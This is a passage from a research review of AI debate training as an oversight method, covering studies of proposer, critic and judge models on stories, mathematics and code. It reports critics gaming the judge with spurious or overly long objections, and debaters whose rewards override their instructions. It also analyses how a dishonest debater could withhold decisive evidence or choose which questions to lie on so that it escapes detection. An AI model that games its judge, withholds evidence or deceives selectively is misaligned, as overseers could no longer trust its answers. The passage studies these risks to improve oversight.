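In most experiments so far, the debaters followed instructions and could not learn from their losses. An early attempt to train debaters (Radhakrishnan, 2023) did not significantly increase judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves about stories the judge could not read. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

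Later studies trained models to write their own answers, which is closer to how a developer would use debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on school competition mathematics, with a weaker AI model as judge. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judge came to reject more and more correct solutions.

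In their own experiment with Gemini models, Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% after training with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with an answer key, which an overseer would not normally have. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. They consider it more important that debate prevented the later fall in accuracy, since a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

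This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The restriction has a drawback, as it does in feature debate, since a critic with 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle error.

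Rewards also overrode instructions. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely confirmed one. Similarly, when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. If the same holds for disclosure, telling a debater to reveal everything relevant will not work for long when withholding information helps it win.

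In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with an answer key. The critic learned to label solutions right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could often tell that an answer was wrong, so the harder part in this setting seems to have been convincing the judge.

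Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each player drew several candidates and kept the one that scored best. If a candidate ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance that a player drawing *n* times ends up with it is

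(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 candidates and ten draws, the top-scoring one has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single random draw.

On programming problems, when the proposer chose the solutions that most impressed the judge, it won more often but was less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Surprisingly, having the critic also select its strongest critiques made little difference. A rebuttal round helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

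Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia's proposer only selects among answers it could already write, and the main results cover just 28 questions. A proposer that trains for thousands of steps can develop habits that work on many questions, and a fixed critic never learns to counter them.

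### Evidence that only one debater has

Unlike the strategic argumentation game, none of these studies gave the two debaters different evidence. In the story debates, both debaters read the same text. In the mathematics, coding and general-knowledge debates, they were usually copies of one model given the same question. Kenton and colleagues let each debater reason in private before speaking, but either could in principle have worked out whatever the other did.

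Only the studies that examined lost debates recorded anything about omitted evidence. Khan and colleagues counted poor choices of quotation, Michael and colleagues recorded when judges failed to get key evidence, and the 2024 study of 24 lost debates noted two in which the judge considered only part of the question. The 2026 studies report accuracy, rewards and changes of mind, but not how often a debater left out something that would have changed the verdict. They also don't measure how often an honest debater met an argument whose flaw it could not find, and the main examples of that are still the human debates about physics.

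A high win rate for the honest side does not rule out stronger withholding strategies. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in the story debates, but the honest debater there could fill in any omission, so this result does not predict how judges would do if only the dishonest debater had the decisive page.

The dishonest debaters also searched very little. Suppose one in every thousand arguments a model might write omits exactly the facts that would expose its case. A debater that writes 16 candidates has a 1.6% chance of producing such an argument on a given turn, and one that writes 50 has a 4.9% chance. A debater that learns the strategy during training could use it every time. When Kenton and colleagues pitted players from nearby stages of training against each other, neither side showed clear improvement after about 40% of the run. This suggests play had stabilized, but a new opponent trained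 specifically to beat the final version might still win.

Average results can miss another risk, because experimenters usually decide which side a debater takes. Suppose the dishonest side would win on 12 of 100 questions, and a model can recognise those 12. If it has to lie on every question, it loses 88 times and debate looks safe. If it can choose its own answers, it can lie on those 12, tell the truth on the other 88, and never lose. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended assigned statements, so their figures measure average performance, not the worst cases a debater could seek out.

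An experimenter could use the existing story debates to test what happens when a debater withholds evidence. For each question, both debaters would see the full story in one group of debates, while only the dishonest debater would see a decisive passage in the other. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the groups would measure the damage done by one-sided evidence. Training the dishonest debater under the second condition would show whether that damage grows as the debater learns what to leave out.
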